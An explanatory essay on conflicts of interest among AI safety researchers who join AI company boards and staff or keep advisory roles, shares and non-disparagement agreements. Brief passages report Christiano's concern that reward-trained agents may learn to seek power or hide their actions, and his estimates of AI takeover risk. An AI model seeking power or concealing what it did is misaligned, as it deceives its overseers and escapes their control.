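Christiano had already worked in a company, a non-profit and government. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to align advanced AI systems with human interests. He later joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he worked on testing the most capable models.

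In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that he is joining the boards of both OpenAI and the non-profit. The Foundation says he is a director of the non-profit only and a "non-voting observer" on the board of OpenAI Group, which lets him hear the company directors' discussions. The Foundation made the appointment, so its account is more reliable.

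OpenAI had promised the California Attorney General that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. Shortly before Christiano's appointment was announced, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not named one. His appointment came just before the deadline and appears to fulfil the promise, although the agreement refers to a "current" director, which could literally mean someone already on the board in 2025. If nobody has left the Safety and Security Committee, two of its five members now have no vote at the company, while the other three still do.

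Axios describes Christiano's government post in the past tense, whereas the OpenAI Foundation described him as a current senior adviser to CAISI. The Foundation said that in this post he will "recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal limits his role in government decisions but not in decisions at OpenAI. Because it covers evaluations of every company's models, he also cannot test the models of OpenAI's competitors for the government, and CAISI loses one of its most experienced people from that work.

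These terms do not cover Christiano's non-profit, ARC. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him in November as its head. The Foundation plans to fund alignment research, which is what ARC does. There is no sign that ARC has asked for a grant, but if it did, Christiano would need to stay out of the Foundation's decision as well.

### Christiano's reasons

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave a bleak account of the industry he was helping to oversee. He thought companies might fully automate AI research in several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, which could make the next improvement faster. He argued that within six months of full automation, the field might make more progress in its methods than it had made in almost a decade.

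He also worried about how companies train AI agents. They reward agents for succeeding at tasks, and an agent trained to earn as much reward as possible may learn to seek power or hide what it has done. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable.

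Christiano argued that a leading developer could reduce the risk considerably on its own by improving its safeguards, slowing down when necessary and publishing evidence about how well its precautions worked. He was encouraged that the committee's other members took the danger seriously. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked people to judge the company by results they could check for themselves.

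A director cannot fully control how a company benefits from their reputation. The announcement of Christiano's appointment praised him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". Readers who trust him may well trust OpenAI a little more because he is a director, whatever disclaimer he attaches.

### The dispute over joining

Some people in AI safety were dismayed that Christiano joined the board. One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to act with less integrity than they should have. The critic argued that AI companies have captured much of the safety community, that resisting this requires people who will describe the companies' conduct plainly, and that by joining the board Christiano was in effect committing not to do so.

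Christiano's history gives the objection some support. When a reader asked, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement when he left in 2021 and had never discussed it publicly. The agreement included a promise not to disparage the company, the kind of term OpenAI said in 2024 it would drop. For part of the time before he confirmed this, he was a prominent voice on AI safety, and his audience did not know about the promise. Once asked, he answered at length, and said that he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and owned none now. His position on equity, at least, is much clearer than Zaremba's.

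Others replied that the safety community could divide the work. Some thoughtful people could join powerful institutions and argue from within, accepting that they would speak less freely in public, while others stayed outside and spoke bluntly. This is a reasonable strategy for a movement, but the public loses something when a person whose opinion many others rely on goes quiet. Christiano had already begun to speak less in public after joining the government, so the loss may have been smaller than it first appeared.

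He has continued to speak publicly about AI risk since joining the OpenAI Foundation. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also called for AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now. He argued that their security was too poor to prevent theft, so if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and carry on (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

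Christiano criticised OpenAI and Anthropic by name. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both companies' systems, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms, and that repairing the security would take months, perhaps a year. Few company directors would say this about a business they oversee, particularly one that may soon sell shares to the public. The interview is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that joining OpenAI would stop him from discussing the companies honestly.

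A weaker version of this concern remains. Christiano spoke as a private citizen and did not reveal what the board thought. He criticised failings that OpenAI shared with a competitor, which is easier than attacking a decision his fellow directors had made. Some readers of his September statement also understood him to be writing more softly than he would have if he were not a director. If they are right, his real opinions may be somewhat harsher than the ones he publishes.

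His proposal also goes beyond anything the Safety and Security Committee is known to have done. The committee has asked for delays to particular models, but Christiano wants companies to stop developing better training methods. The committee might have the authority to order this, and on a safety question its members may not weigh the cost to shareholders. He may already have proposed such a halt at OpenAI and lost the vote, or he may think a halt would work only if Anthropic joined it. The committee does not publish its votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether he has acted on his published views there.

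## Leaving a safety non-profit or funder for an AI company

Christiano joined the board of the charity that controls OpenAI while still running his own non-profit. Others have left safety non-profits, or the foundations that fund them, to work at an AI company. Their usual reason is that the companies will build powerful AI anyway, so someone who wants it to be safe should work where the decisions are made.

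Critics may wonder whether a funder or evaluator who joins an AI company was lenient with it earlier because it might offer them a job, as they do when a firm hires its former auditor. They may also worry that hiring a respected safety expert makes the company look more responsible than it is.

### Holden Karnofsky's route to Anthropic

Karnofsky had close ties to AI companies long before he worked for one. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he then ran, recommended giving $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was still entirely a non-profit. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it cared more about gaining influence over OpenAI's approach to safety than about paying for its research. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage work on alignment. Open Philanthropy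 received no equity.

The same page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. That August, Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing disclosures of this kind and took down most of its old ones, but left the OpenAI disclosure up. It explained in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* that some disclosures had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees.

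The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Daniela Amodei, by then Karnofsky's wife, became Anthropic's president while he was helping to run one of the largest funders of AI safety.

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in stages. He had been co-chief executive with Alexander Berger since 2021, and in March 2023 he took leave to work directly on AI safety. When Berger became sole chief executive that July, Open Philanthropy made Karnofsky its director of AI strategy. In April 2024 he moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He said then that, given his marriage, Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his part in its funding decisions.

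Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported it a month later, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile. He became a "member of technical staff", a title Anthropic gives to almost everyone, and reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic should have in place as its models become more capable.

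Karnofsky had helped to develop the idea behind such policies in 2023, with Christiano and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He was an unpaid adviser to METR for a time but is no longer affiliated with it. METR's biography of him, *Holden Karnofsky*, disclosed his marriage and his financial interest, through his wife, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky gave a personal reason for the move in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He said that much of what a non-profit offers is its neutrality, and that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked. That is a good reason for him to prefer Anthropic to a non-profit, but it also implies that he already lacked neutrality between 2021 and 2023, when he was one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives.

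### Joe Carlsmith's essay

Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led the team that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He left on 31 October 2025 and was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November. He works on Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave.

Carlsmith explained his decision in a long essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published on 3 November. He saw at least a 10% chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future, and thought Anthropic itself might play an important role in such a disaster. He wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any company to build superintelligence with the present state of knowledge.

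One reader commented that this fully justified not working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently.

Carlsmith had doubts about the job as well as the employer, because the greatest danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would not help much with that. He thought the work was still worth trying because a model that faithfully followed flawed instructions could also do great harm, and because his background suited him to it. He also wanted to see firsthand how a leading company develops AI, after years of writing about it from a distance.

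Between them, Carlsmith and Karnofsky have given a full public defence of working inside an AI company. Their argument depends on four claims:

- The company will build powerful AI whether or not this person joins.
- Safety-minded staff change what the company does.
- The change does more good than the staff do harm by helping the company and lending it credibility.
- If that stops being true, they will leave or speak out.

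### Would the company build it anyway?

Almost no individual could stop a leading AI company by declining to work there. But hundreds of safety-minded people may be following the same reasoning, and it is less obvious that they could not stop one if they all declined.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining developers want to win and would take up the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to develop more slowly, but he thinks the world would be worse off if the most cautious people withdrew.

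Karnofsky said that Anthropic can support its safety work partly because it has a talent advantage, and that many of its best people joined to do that work. If they had all refused, other companies might still build powerful AI, but Anthropic might not be a leading company. The case for joining therefore depends on Anthropic being better than the competitors that would have taken its place, which is much harder to establish than the claim that somebody will build powerful AI.

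Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, suggested that the leaders of other companies might privately want to slow down too. If so, each company might be racing only because it expects the others to, and an agreement could help them all. Karnofsky replied that he knew enough about the main players to doubt it. Carlsmith likewise argued that some developers seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does. Anthropic could test this by publicly offering to pause if its main competitors did the same, with inspectors to check. Their responses would be better evidence than guesses about their leaders' private opinions.

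In 2024, OpenAI lost both leaders of its alignment team and many of their colleagues, yet it remained one of the leading developers. This supports Karnofsky's view, but only weakly, because most of those who left worked on safety. Losing the same number of engineers who train the largest models might have slowed the company much more.

Even if the company would carry on regardless, joining it may not be the best choice. One critic thought Carlsmith should have considered opposing Anthropic, perhaps by lobbying for an international treaty, which is close to what Connor Leahy did at ControlAI. Carlsmith supports restraints on AI development, but he thinks a pause is valuable largely because it gives researchers time to make AI safe, so some people should be doing that research now. He also thinks a company can help the cause of restraint by publishing credible evidence of danger. These are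 reasons for a movement to have people both in AI companies and in advocacy, but they don't settle where a gifted public writer would do the most good.

### What safety staff can change

Karnofsky described three ways in which a leading AI company can reduce risk. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can attract good recruits by behaving responsibly, which puts pressure on other companies to do the same. It can also study its own models and publish its findings. His examples from Anthropic included filters that make it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make a model harder to steal.

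A sceptic could accept that these measures are useful but doubt that any particular recruit made the difference. Karnofsky himself observed that when a company's safety staff leave, it tends to move other employees into safety work. If so, a safety expert who joins may partly be replacing someone the company would have assigned anyway. The expert might do the work better, but would add less than the full value of the work.

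Competition could also leave safety staff with little room to change anything. Wiblin asked whether Anthropic might spend all its resources on keeping up with richer competitors, and Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility". Carlsmith was wary of any case for joining that relied on Anthropic making commercially crippling sacrifices. Karnofsky and Carlsmith therefore claim only that safety staff can win improvements that don't hurt the company's business much.

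Karnofsky compared this to Open Philanthropy's work on animal welfare. Campaigners it funded persuaded many food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, partly because the change was cheap. But the campaigners were outsiders who threatened the companies with bad publicity, so the comparison supports outside pressure at least as well as it supports taking a job at an AI company. Karnofsky answered that someone first has to work out which changes are effective without burdening companies much, and that an AI company's own staff are well placed to do that.

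Open Philanthropy's partnership with OpenAI was an early attempt to influence an AI company from inside. It planned to ask each year whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. While Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board, the Amodeis and several colleagues left, partly over safety, so his presence there had evidently not resolved their concerns. It may still have helped. One defender of the grant later wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety on the board, but that it was hard to know what would have happened without him.

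The best evidence that safety staff influence a company's decisions would be a decision that cost the company money and that it would not have made without them. Internal records could show this, though companies seldom publish them. Outsiders can compare successive versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy to see whether the safeguards became stricter or looser while Karnofsky worked on it.

Even this comparison is hard to make, because people disagree about what these policies promised. Karnofsky said they were never meant to commit a company to stopping unilaterally. METR's original proposal let a company continue without adequate safeguards if its competitors were doing so, provided it was open about the situation. Many readers took the policies as firm promises and saw later revisions as a betrayal. They could take a revision that Karnofsky considered a clarification as proof that working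 inside a company had failed.

### Help, credibility and lost talent

Carlsmith thought that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but he was less sure than he wanted to be. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he acknowledged that this exercise could mislead anyone who forgot to consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also thought a safety researcher could do good at a company that was harmful overall, so his decision to join did not depend entirely on his view of Anthropic.

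The benefits of safety work are hard to compare with the help it gives the company, because the same work often provides both. Karnofsky mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method Christiano helped develop. It spread across the industry, and people still argue about whether it made AI safer or mainly more useful to customers. Carlsmith's job is similarly ambiguous, because a Claude with better judgement should be both safer and easier to sell.

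Anthropic may gain credibility too, because Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at a funder, publishing careful arguments about the dangers of AI. He wrote his essay partly to show how far his endorsement of Anthropic went. He said he was more worried about misaligned AI than the typical employee appeared to be, that he might have pushed harder for regulation, and that the company had been wrong to use secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since abandoned. But most people who hear about the move won't have read the essay, and will know only that a prominent expert on AI risk chose to work at Anthropic.

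Governments and non-profits also lose the people Anthropic hires, and losing an experienced team leader matters in a field of perhaps one or two thousand people. Carlsmith acknowledged that having so many safety experts at one company could encourage groupthink, make them reluctant to criticise it and leave other organisations short of talent. He decided to join anyway because he thought his particular work would be more valuable there.

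Karnofsky suggested that eight or nine in ten talented, safety-minded employees should go to the most responsible company they can find, and the other one or two to a company that needs them more. He reasoned that if the best safety people went mainly to the worst companies, a company would gain no recruiting advantage from behaving well. The rule is sensible for people who have already decided to work at an AI company, but it doesn't cover how many should stay at non-profits, where the shortage of talented safety people may be worse.

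Nobody can measure all these effects precisely, but some evidence would help. If Open Philanthropy quickly replaced Carlsmith with someone as good, his departure did little harm to outside research. The harm from lending Anthropic credibility would be much easier to see if legislators cited the company's experts as a reason not to regulate it.

### Will they leave or speak out?

Carlsmith settled some terms with Anthropic before he joined. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. He also agreed to keep the company's communications staff informally updated. If he can't do the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

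Carlsmith has kept publishing. He posted a talk in December 2025 on how human-like safe AI should be, and an essay in January 2026 on building AI that does philosophy the way people do. These show that he has time and permission to write, but not whether he would publicly oppose an important decision by his employer. He said in advance that he would not feel obliged to object every time he disagreed.

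Carlsmith's judgement might change before he notices any reason to leave. He recognised this risk and planned to stay in touch with people who held a range of views. He would not promise to avoid moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, because they might turn out to be right. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder for outsiders to rely on his intention to leave, since they can't easily tell whether someone has learned something new or gradually absorbed the company's view.

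Money could have a similar effect. Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic equity for now, but was open to giving it up later. One reader objected that someone shaping Claude's behaviour should not stand to lose a fortune if he concluded that further training was unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that the value of their equity hardly crossed their mind when they argued for costly safety measures. Another reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

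Neither Carlsmith nor Karnofsky has said clearly when he would leave. Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, but he did not specify the conditions in his essay. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he would want no part in developing an AI that could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. Almost anyone would stop at that point. If the danger were uncertain, which seems much more likely, he would ask whether stopping might persuade governments or competitors to act. This gives him wide discretion in the cases where his judgement would matter most.

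Resigning would also achieve less for Karnofsky than for most employees, since he would still be married to Anthropic's president. It would separate Carlsmith from the company more fully.

Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and the founders of Anthropic all left OpenAI over safety. Their departures became public, but employees who had similar doubts and stayed are mostly unknown to the public. Someone about to join a company could make a promise to resign over safety easier to check by writing down which events would make them leave and giving the list to a trusted outsider.

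### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Some researchers leave the non-profit sector because they don't share the fears about AI that are common there. Epoch AI, a non-profit founded in 2022, studies trends in AI and builds tests of what models can do. On 17 April 2025 one of its co-founders, Tamay Besiroglu, announced a company called Mechanize with two Epoch colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. They planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to help developers create AI that can do people's jobs. Their eventual goal was to automate the entire economy, and they noted that workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year.

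The founders of Mechanize thought that rapid automation would make people much richer and that the safety movement had exaggerated the risks, so they did not need to justify their move as a way to change a company from inside.

The announcement provoked an angry response, which Dyos (2025) covered in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. According to TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025), one of Epoch's directors joked about receiving "a comms crisis" as a birthday present. Epoch shared the announcement and wished its departing staff well.

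Critics complained that charitable research had ended up serving a commercial venture. Much of Epoch's money had come from Open Philanthropy, and some people felt that donors worried about AI had paid to train the founders of Mechanize, a company that would speed up AI development. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's tests. Another commenter noted that Epoch had raised money in early 2023 to cover its costs until September 2025, and asked whether it should have offered to return the unspent money if its views had changed since then.

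Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, replied that its staff held a variety of views and that he had tried to be open about his growing scepticism of AI risk. He said Epoch's research was meant to be useful to people whatever they believed. For example, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, relied heavily on Epoch's work even though Sevilla disagreed with its outlook. He stayed at Epoch. Others pointed out that the founders of Mechanize had publicly argued against the usual case for AI risk, so their funders could have known their views.

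There are good answers to the charge of betrayal. Donors who paid for research on AI trends received it, and safety campaigners can use Epoch's published work as freely as Mechanize can. A charity that studies how fast AI is improving will also naturally attract people who want AI to improve faster.

The answers do not settle whether Mechanize gained anything that was not public. It would be more serious if the founders had planned their product on Epoch's time or taken unpublished tests with them. One critic pointed to a social media post claiming that they had worked on closely related things while at Epoch, but accepted that it would be too strong to say they had definitely built Mechanize there. Apollo Research paid for its non-profit's intellectual property when it became a company. It is unclear whether Mechanize and Epoch made a similar agreement, or whether Epoch had anything for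 Mechanize to buy.

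## Consultancies, shares and other ties kept after a move

Outsiders know little about the terms on which Mechanize's founders left Epoch AI, or on which most people leave AI companies for safety non-profits. Someone who moves from a company to a non-profit may still take fees from the company, own part of it, be obliged not to talk about it, live with someone who works there or rely on it for access to its models. Each of these is a retained tie, meaning a link to a former organisation that continues after the move. Similar ties can begin later, when a company recruits the head of a non-profit as an adviser.

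Some ties give a person something the company can take away, such as a consulting contract or early access to a model. A company normally can't take back shares, but their owner gets richer when the company does well. A promise of silence restricts the person more directly, because it makes certain statements a breach of contract.

### Paid consultancies

A departing leader who becomes a consultant signs a new contract with the company, usually with an hourly or monthly rate and a confidentiality clause. The leader earns an income by helping with unfinished work and stays up to date with what the company is doing.

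A consultancy's fee may be worth less than the equity that comes with it. Employees usually earn their shares gradually, through vesting, and lose any unvested shares when they leave. But a company can let a former employee's shares keep vesting while they consult for it. Someone with $400,000 of shares due to vest over the next year could earn more from a consultancy with a token fee than from a charity's salary. A leader who discloses a consultancy should therefore say whether it comes with equity.

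Consulting contracts often let either side withdraw at short notice, so a consultant who publishes a harsh report could soon lose the work. The consultant can see this risk without any threat from the company. In return, the non-profit gets a leader who knows what the company is currently building. The leader could not tell colleagues most of what they know, but could steer them away from research that the company has already done or that its next model will make obsolete.

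There seems to be no documented case of a leader who left a major AI company for a safety non-profit and stayed on as the company's paid consultant. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because private companies don't publish lists of their consultants. An American charity's annual tax filing shows what the charity and related organisations pay its leaders, but not what an unrelated company pays them.

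The cases on record are mostly advisory or oversight posts with little or no pay. Connor Leahy advised the non-profit ControlAI while he was running a company, Conjecture. Paul Christiano was running his non-profit, ARC, when Anthropic named him in 2023 as one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose some of its directors. At the time, ARC still included the evaluation team that later became METR, which had tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

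The team became a separate organisation in December 2023, and Christiano left the trust the following year to join the government. For a few months, though, he led an evaluator while helping to oversee one of the companies it had tested. He held no Anthropic shares as a trustee, but people tend to want the institutions they help oversee to do well.

### Dan Hendrycks's advisory roles

Dan Hendrycks, who founded and runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, is the best-documented example of a safety leader who advises AI companies. He was already running CAIS when they recruited him. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he began advising Musk on safety when Musk founded xAI in 2023. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels other companies' training data.

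Hendrycks said xAI paid him $1 a year and Scale AI $12, and that he had no equity in either. He also said he turned down about $20 million of xAI shares. An adviser on these terms has almost no financial reason to protect the companies and would lose almost no income by resigning.

Hendrycks could still lose his access to Musk and his chance to influence how xAI tests its models, which may matter more than money to someone who has made AI safety his career. Besides cheap advice, the companies may gain political connections. Goldman pointed out that Hendrycks was close to Musk, who had backed Donald Trump's campaign, so hiring him might strengthen Scale AI's links with the incoming administration.

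CAIS gained a research partner with money and technical staff. Hendrycks said that he and Scale AI had already worked together for a year on testing the safety and capabilities of models. They later released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a widely used set of very difficult questions for measuring what AI models know.

Hendrycks's role at xAI attracted attention in July 2025, when the company released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. Fortune (2025) noted that most leading developers had published at least some safety information about their most powerful models. xAI did not answer questions about whether a safety report existed. Hendrycks publicly denied that the company had failed to test Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

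As an adviser he was well placed to know, and it is useful to have someone who can correct a false accusation. But xAI had not published the results, so the public had to take his word. Many people would have found the denial more believable from the head of a safety charity than from a company press officer, so his reputation helped xAI. He could have reduced this problem by calling on xAI to publish the results.

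It is unclear whether Hendrycks still advises either company. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a biography for a Singapore government conference on AI, listed the xAI role in April 2025, and Fortune described him as an adviser that July. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, after he had joined, so if he stayed, he has been advising a company almost half owned by one of the leading AI developers.

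His link to xAI matters again because CAIS has campaigned against Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), CAIS also criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally and for lobbying to weaken safety bills.

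A sceptic could object that a man who has advised xAI was attacking a rival at the most damaging moment. The introduction to *The MisAnthropic Statement* mentions that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but singles out Anthropic on the grounds that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. That is a coherent reason, and many signatories have no obvious loyalty to Musk. They include Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who lead two other safety non-profits, and Geoffrey Irving, who signed as chief scientist of Resolution.

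Igor Babuschkin also signed, as a co-founder of xAI and chief executive of River AI. The list gives his jobs but not his shareholdings, so readers cannot tell whether he still owns part of xAI. Organisers of such statements could easily ask signatories to declare any stake in the company they are criticising or in its competitors. In Hendrycks's case, an equally blunt statement from CAIS about xAI would do more to answer the sceptic than his $1 salary does.

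### The Gray Swan stake

Hendrycks did own shares in another company, Gray Swan AI, which develops tools for auditing the risks of AI models. In 2024 he played a large part in drafting SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for the most advanced models. Critics said he had a conflict of interest, because the bill would have required developers to use auditing tools like those Gray Swan was building.

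According to Goldman, he responded that he would divest from Gray Swan and continue as an unpaid adviser. He gave up the shares, according to a later account, though it is unclear when or on what terms. California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan could have biased him towards stricter rules, which would have brought the company more customers. People usually worry about the opposite, that shares will make a safety leader too gentle with AI companies. Hendrycks had been warning about AI for years before he invested in it, so he would almost certainly have supported a bill like SB 1047 anyway. But the shares gave the bill's opponents an easy way to dismiss his arguments, and he was wise to give up the stake. He kept the relationship with Gray Swan, a weaker tie but still worth disclosing when he argues for compulsory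 audits.

Gray Swan is also linked to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, is a senior adviser to it and chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It is unclear how many Gray Swan shares he owns. If OpenAI bought Gray Swan's services, Kolter would be overseeing the safety of one of his own company's customers.

### Shares in a former employer

Equity is probably the most valuable tie most people keep. Even after a company lists on a stock market, existing shareholders often have to wait several months before they can sell.

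A hypothetical example shows how large the sums can be. Suppose that a former Anthropic employee works at a safety non-profit for $150,000 a year and has kept 20,000 Anthropic shares. At the November 2026 offer price of $83, the shares would be worth

20,000 × $83 = $1,660,000.

The price rose 17% on the first day of trading, which would have added

$1,660,000 × 17% = $282,200.

The employee would have gained nearly twice their annual salary from the non-profit in a day, before tax. A fall of $7.50 a share, about 9% of the offer price, would cost them a year of that salary.

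The shares wouldn't necessarily lead this person to soften a report on one of Anthropic's models. If the report took 1% off the offer price, they would lose $16,600, more than a month's salary, but few reports would lower the price that much. The shares are more likely to matter when the non-profit decides its overall aims. If it successfully campaigned for a long pause in AI development and Anthropic lost half its value, the employee would lose $830,000, or about five and a half years' salary.

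Wealth from shares can also make a leader more independent. Someone with $1.66 million can afford to resign on principle, turn down a company's grant or spend a year on research that nobody will fund. They would be just as independent if they sold the shares and kept the cash. This is a reason to pay AI company employees enough to become independent later, but not a reason to let them keep their shares after they join a non-profit.

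It can be hard to tell which statements would make a shareholder richer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, caused a sensation by warning that AI might end humanity. Such a warning might hurt the company, but it might also persuade investors that its technology is extraordinarily powerful. Coxon said he would not profit if his statements raised Anthropic's value, because he had left before his shares vested (Pearl, 2026, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*). Critics who do own shares therefore can't prove they are sincere just by pointing out that they are criticising their own investment.

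Non-profits sometimes attack companies in which their founders have invested. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tegmark, who chairs the institute, still signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. This suggests that a founder's investment does not necessarily stop a non-profit from criticising the company, but it is weaker evidence of how freely the investor would speak.

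### Promises of silence

Confidentiality agreements bind nearly all former employees and cover information such as unreleased models, security weaknesses and business plans. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even criticism based entirely on public information.

Suppose a former employee thinks a company rushed the testing of a model. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, they could call the company reckless but could not publish the internal emails that persuaded them. Under a non-disparagement agreement, they could not safely call it reckless either.

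Confidentiality has benefits for a safety non-profit. A company will explain more to an evaluator whose leader has a record of keeping secrets, and people concerned about AI risk should not want former employees to publish details of how to steal a model. American law also allows some disclosures to the authorities despite confidentiality agreements, particularly reports of suspected crimes. But a company can take a serious risk with a new model without breaking any law, and these exceptions may not cover a former employee who reports it.

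It is much harder to see what a non-profit gains from a non-disparagement agreement. The departing employee may gain severance pay and, if the agreement is mutual, a promise that the company won't criticise them, but the non-profit gets a leader who can't speak candidly about a company they know well. If the agreement is secret, colleagues and audiences may take the leader's silence for approval.

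### OpenAI's exit agreements and Daniel Kokotajlo

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and departing employees also had to keep the agreement itself secret, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month. The company could cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused to sign, and it could exclude former employees from the occasional sales at which they could turn their equity into cash.

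This was much harsher than withholding a bonus. Vested equity is pay for work already done, and at OpenAI it was often worth more than everything else an employee owned.

By refusing to sign, Kokotajlo risked losing vested equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He risked the whole amount for the right to speak at all, whereas the person in the hypothetical example above, whose shares are worth almost the same, might lose a few thousand dollars by publishing a critical report.

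After Piper's report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision on vested equity and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but the company had used the threat of losing equity in its dealings with departing employees.

OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the promise was mutual, and removed the terms from its exit papers. Kokotajlo therefore did not have to forfeit his equity after all, but it is unclear whether he still holds it. This matters because he now runs the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts of rapid AI progress could affect what investors will pay for OpenAI.

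Jacob Hilton, who had moved from OpenAI to ARC, wrote after the policy changed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement only to avoid losing his vested equity. Until the change, he had been working at a safety non-profit under a promise not to criticise OpenAI or mention the promise itself. Christiano had signed the agreement too.

It is hard to tell how much criticism the agreements prevented. Hilton and Christiano both worked mainly on technical research and might have said little about OpenAI anyway. But donors, colleagues and journalists could not take the promises into account while they were secret. A leader who openly said they had agreed not to criticise OpenAI would have misled nobody, although they would have been less useful as a commentator.

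In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped to organise an open letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Companies have better grounds for resisting that last request, because it would let an employee decide which secrets the public needs to know. A well-run company would lose very little by agreeing to the request about non-disparagement agreements.

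### The allegation against Anthropic

Within weeks, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong wrote that Anthropic had also asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022 and later joined Google DeepMind, confirmed he had signed one.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had routinely put such terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. Anthropic had come to think the practice conflicted with its mission, and had begun removing the terms that June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

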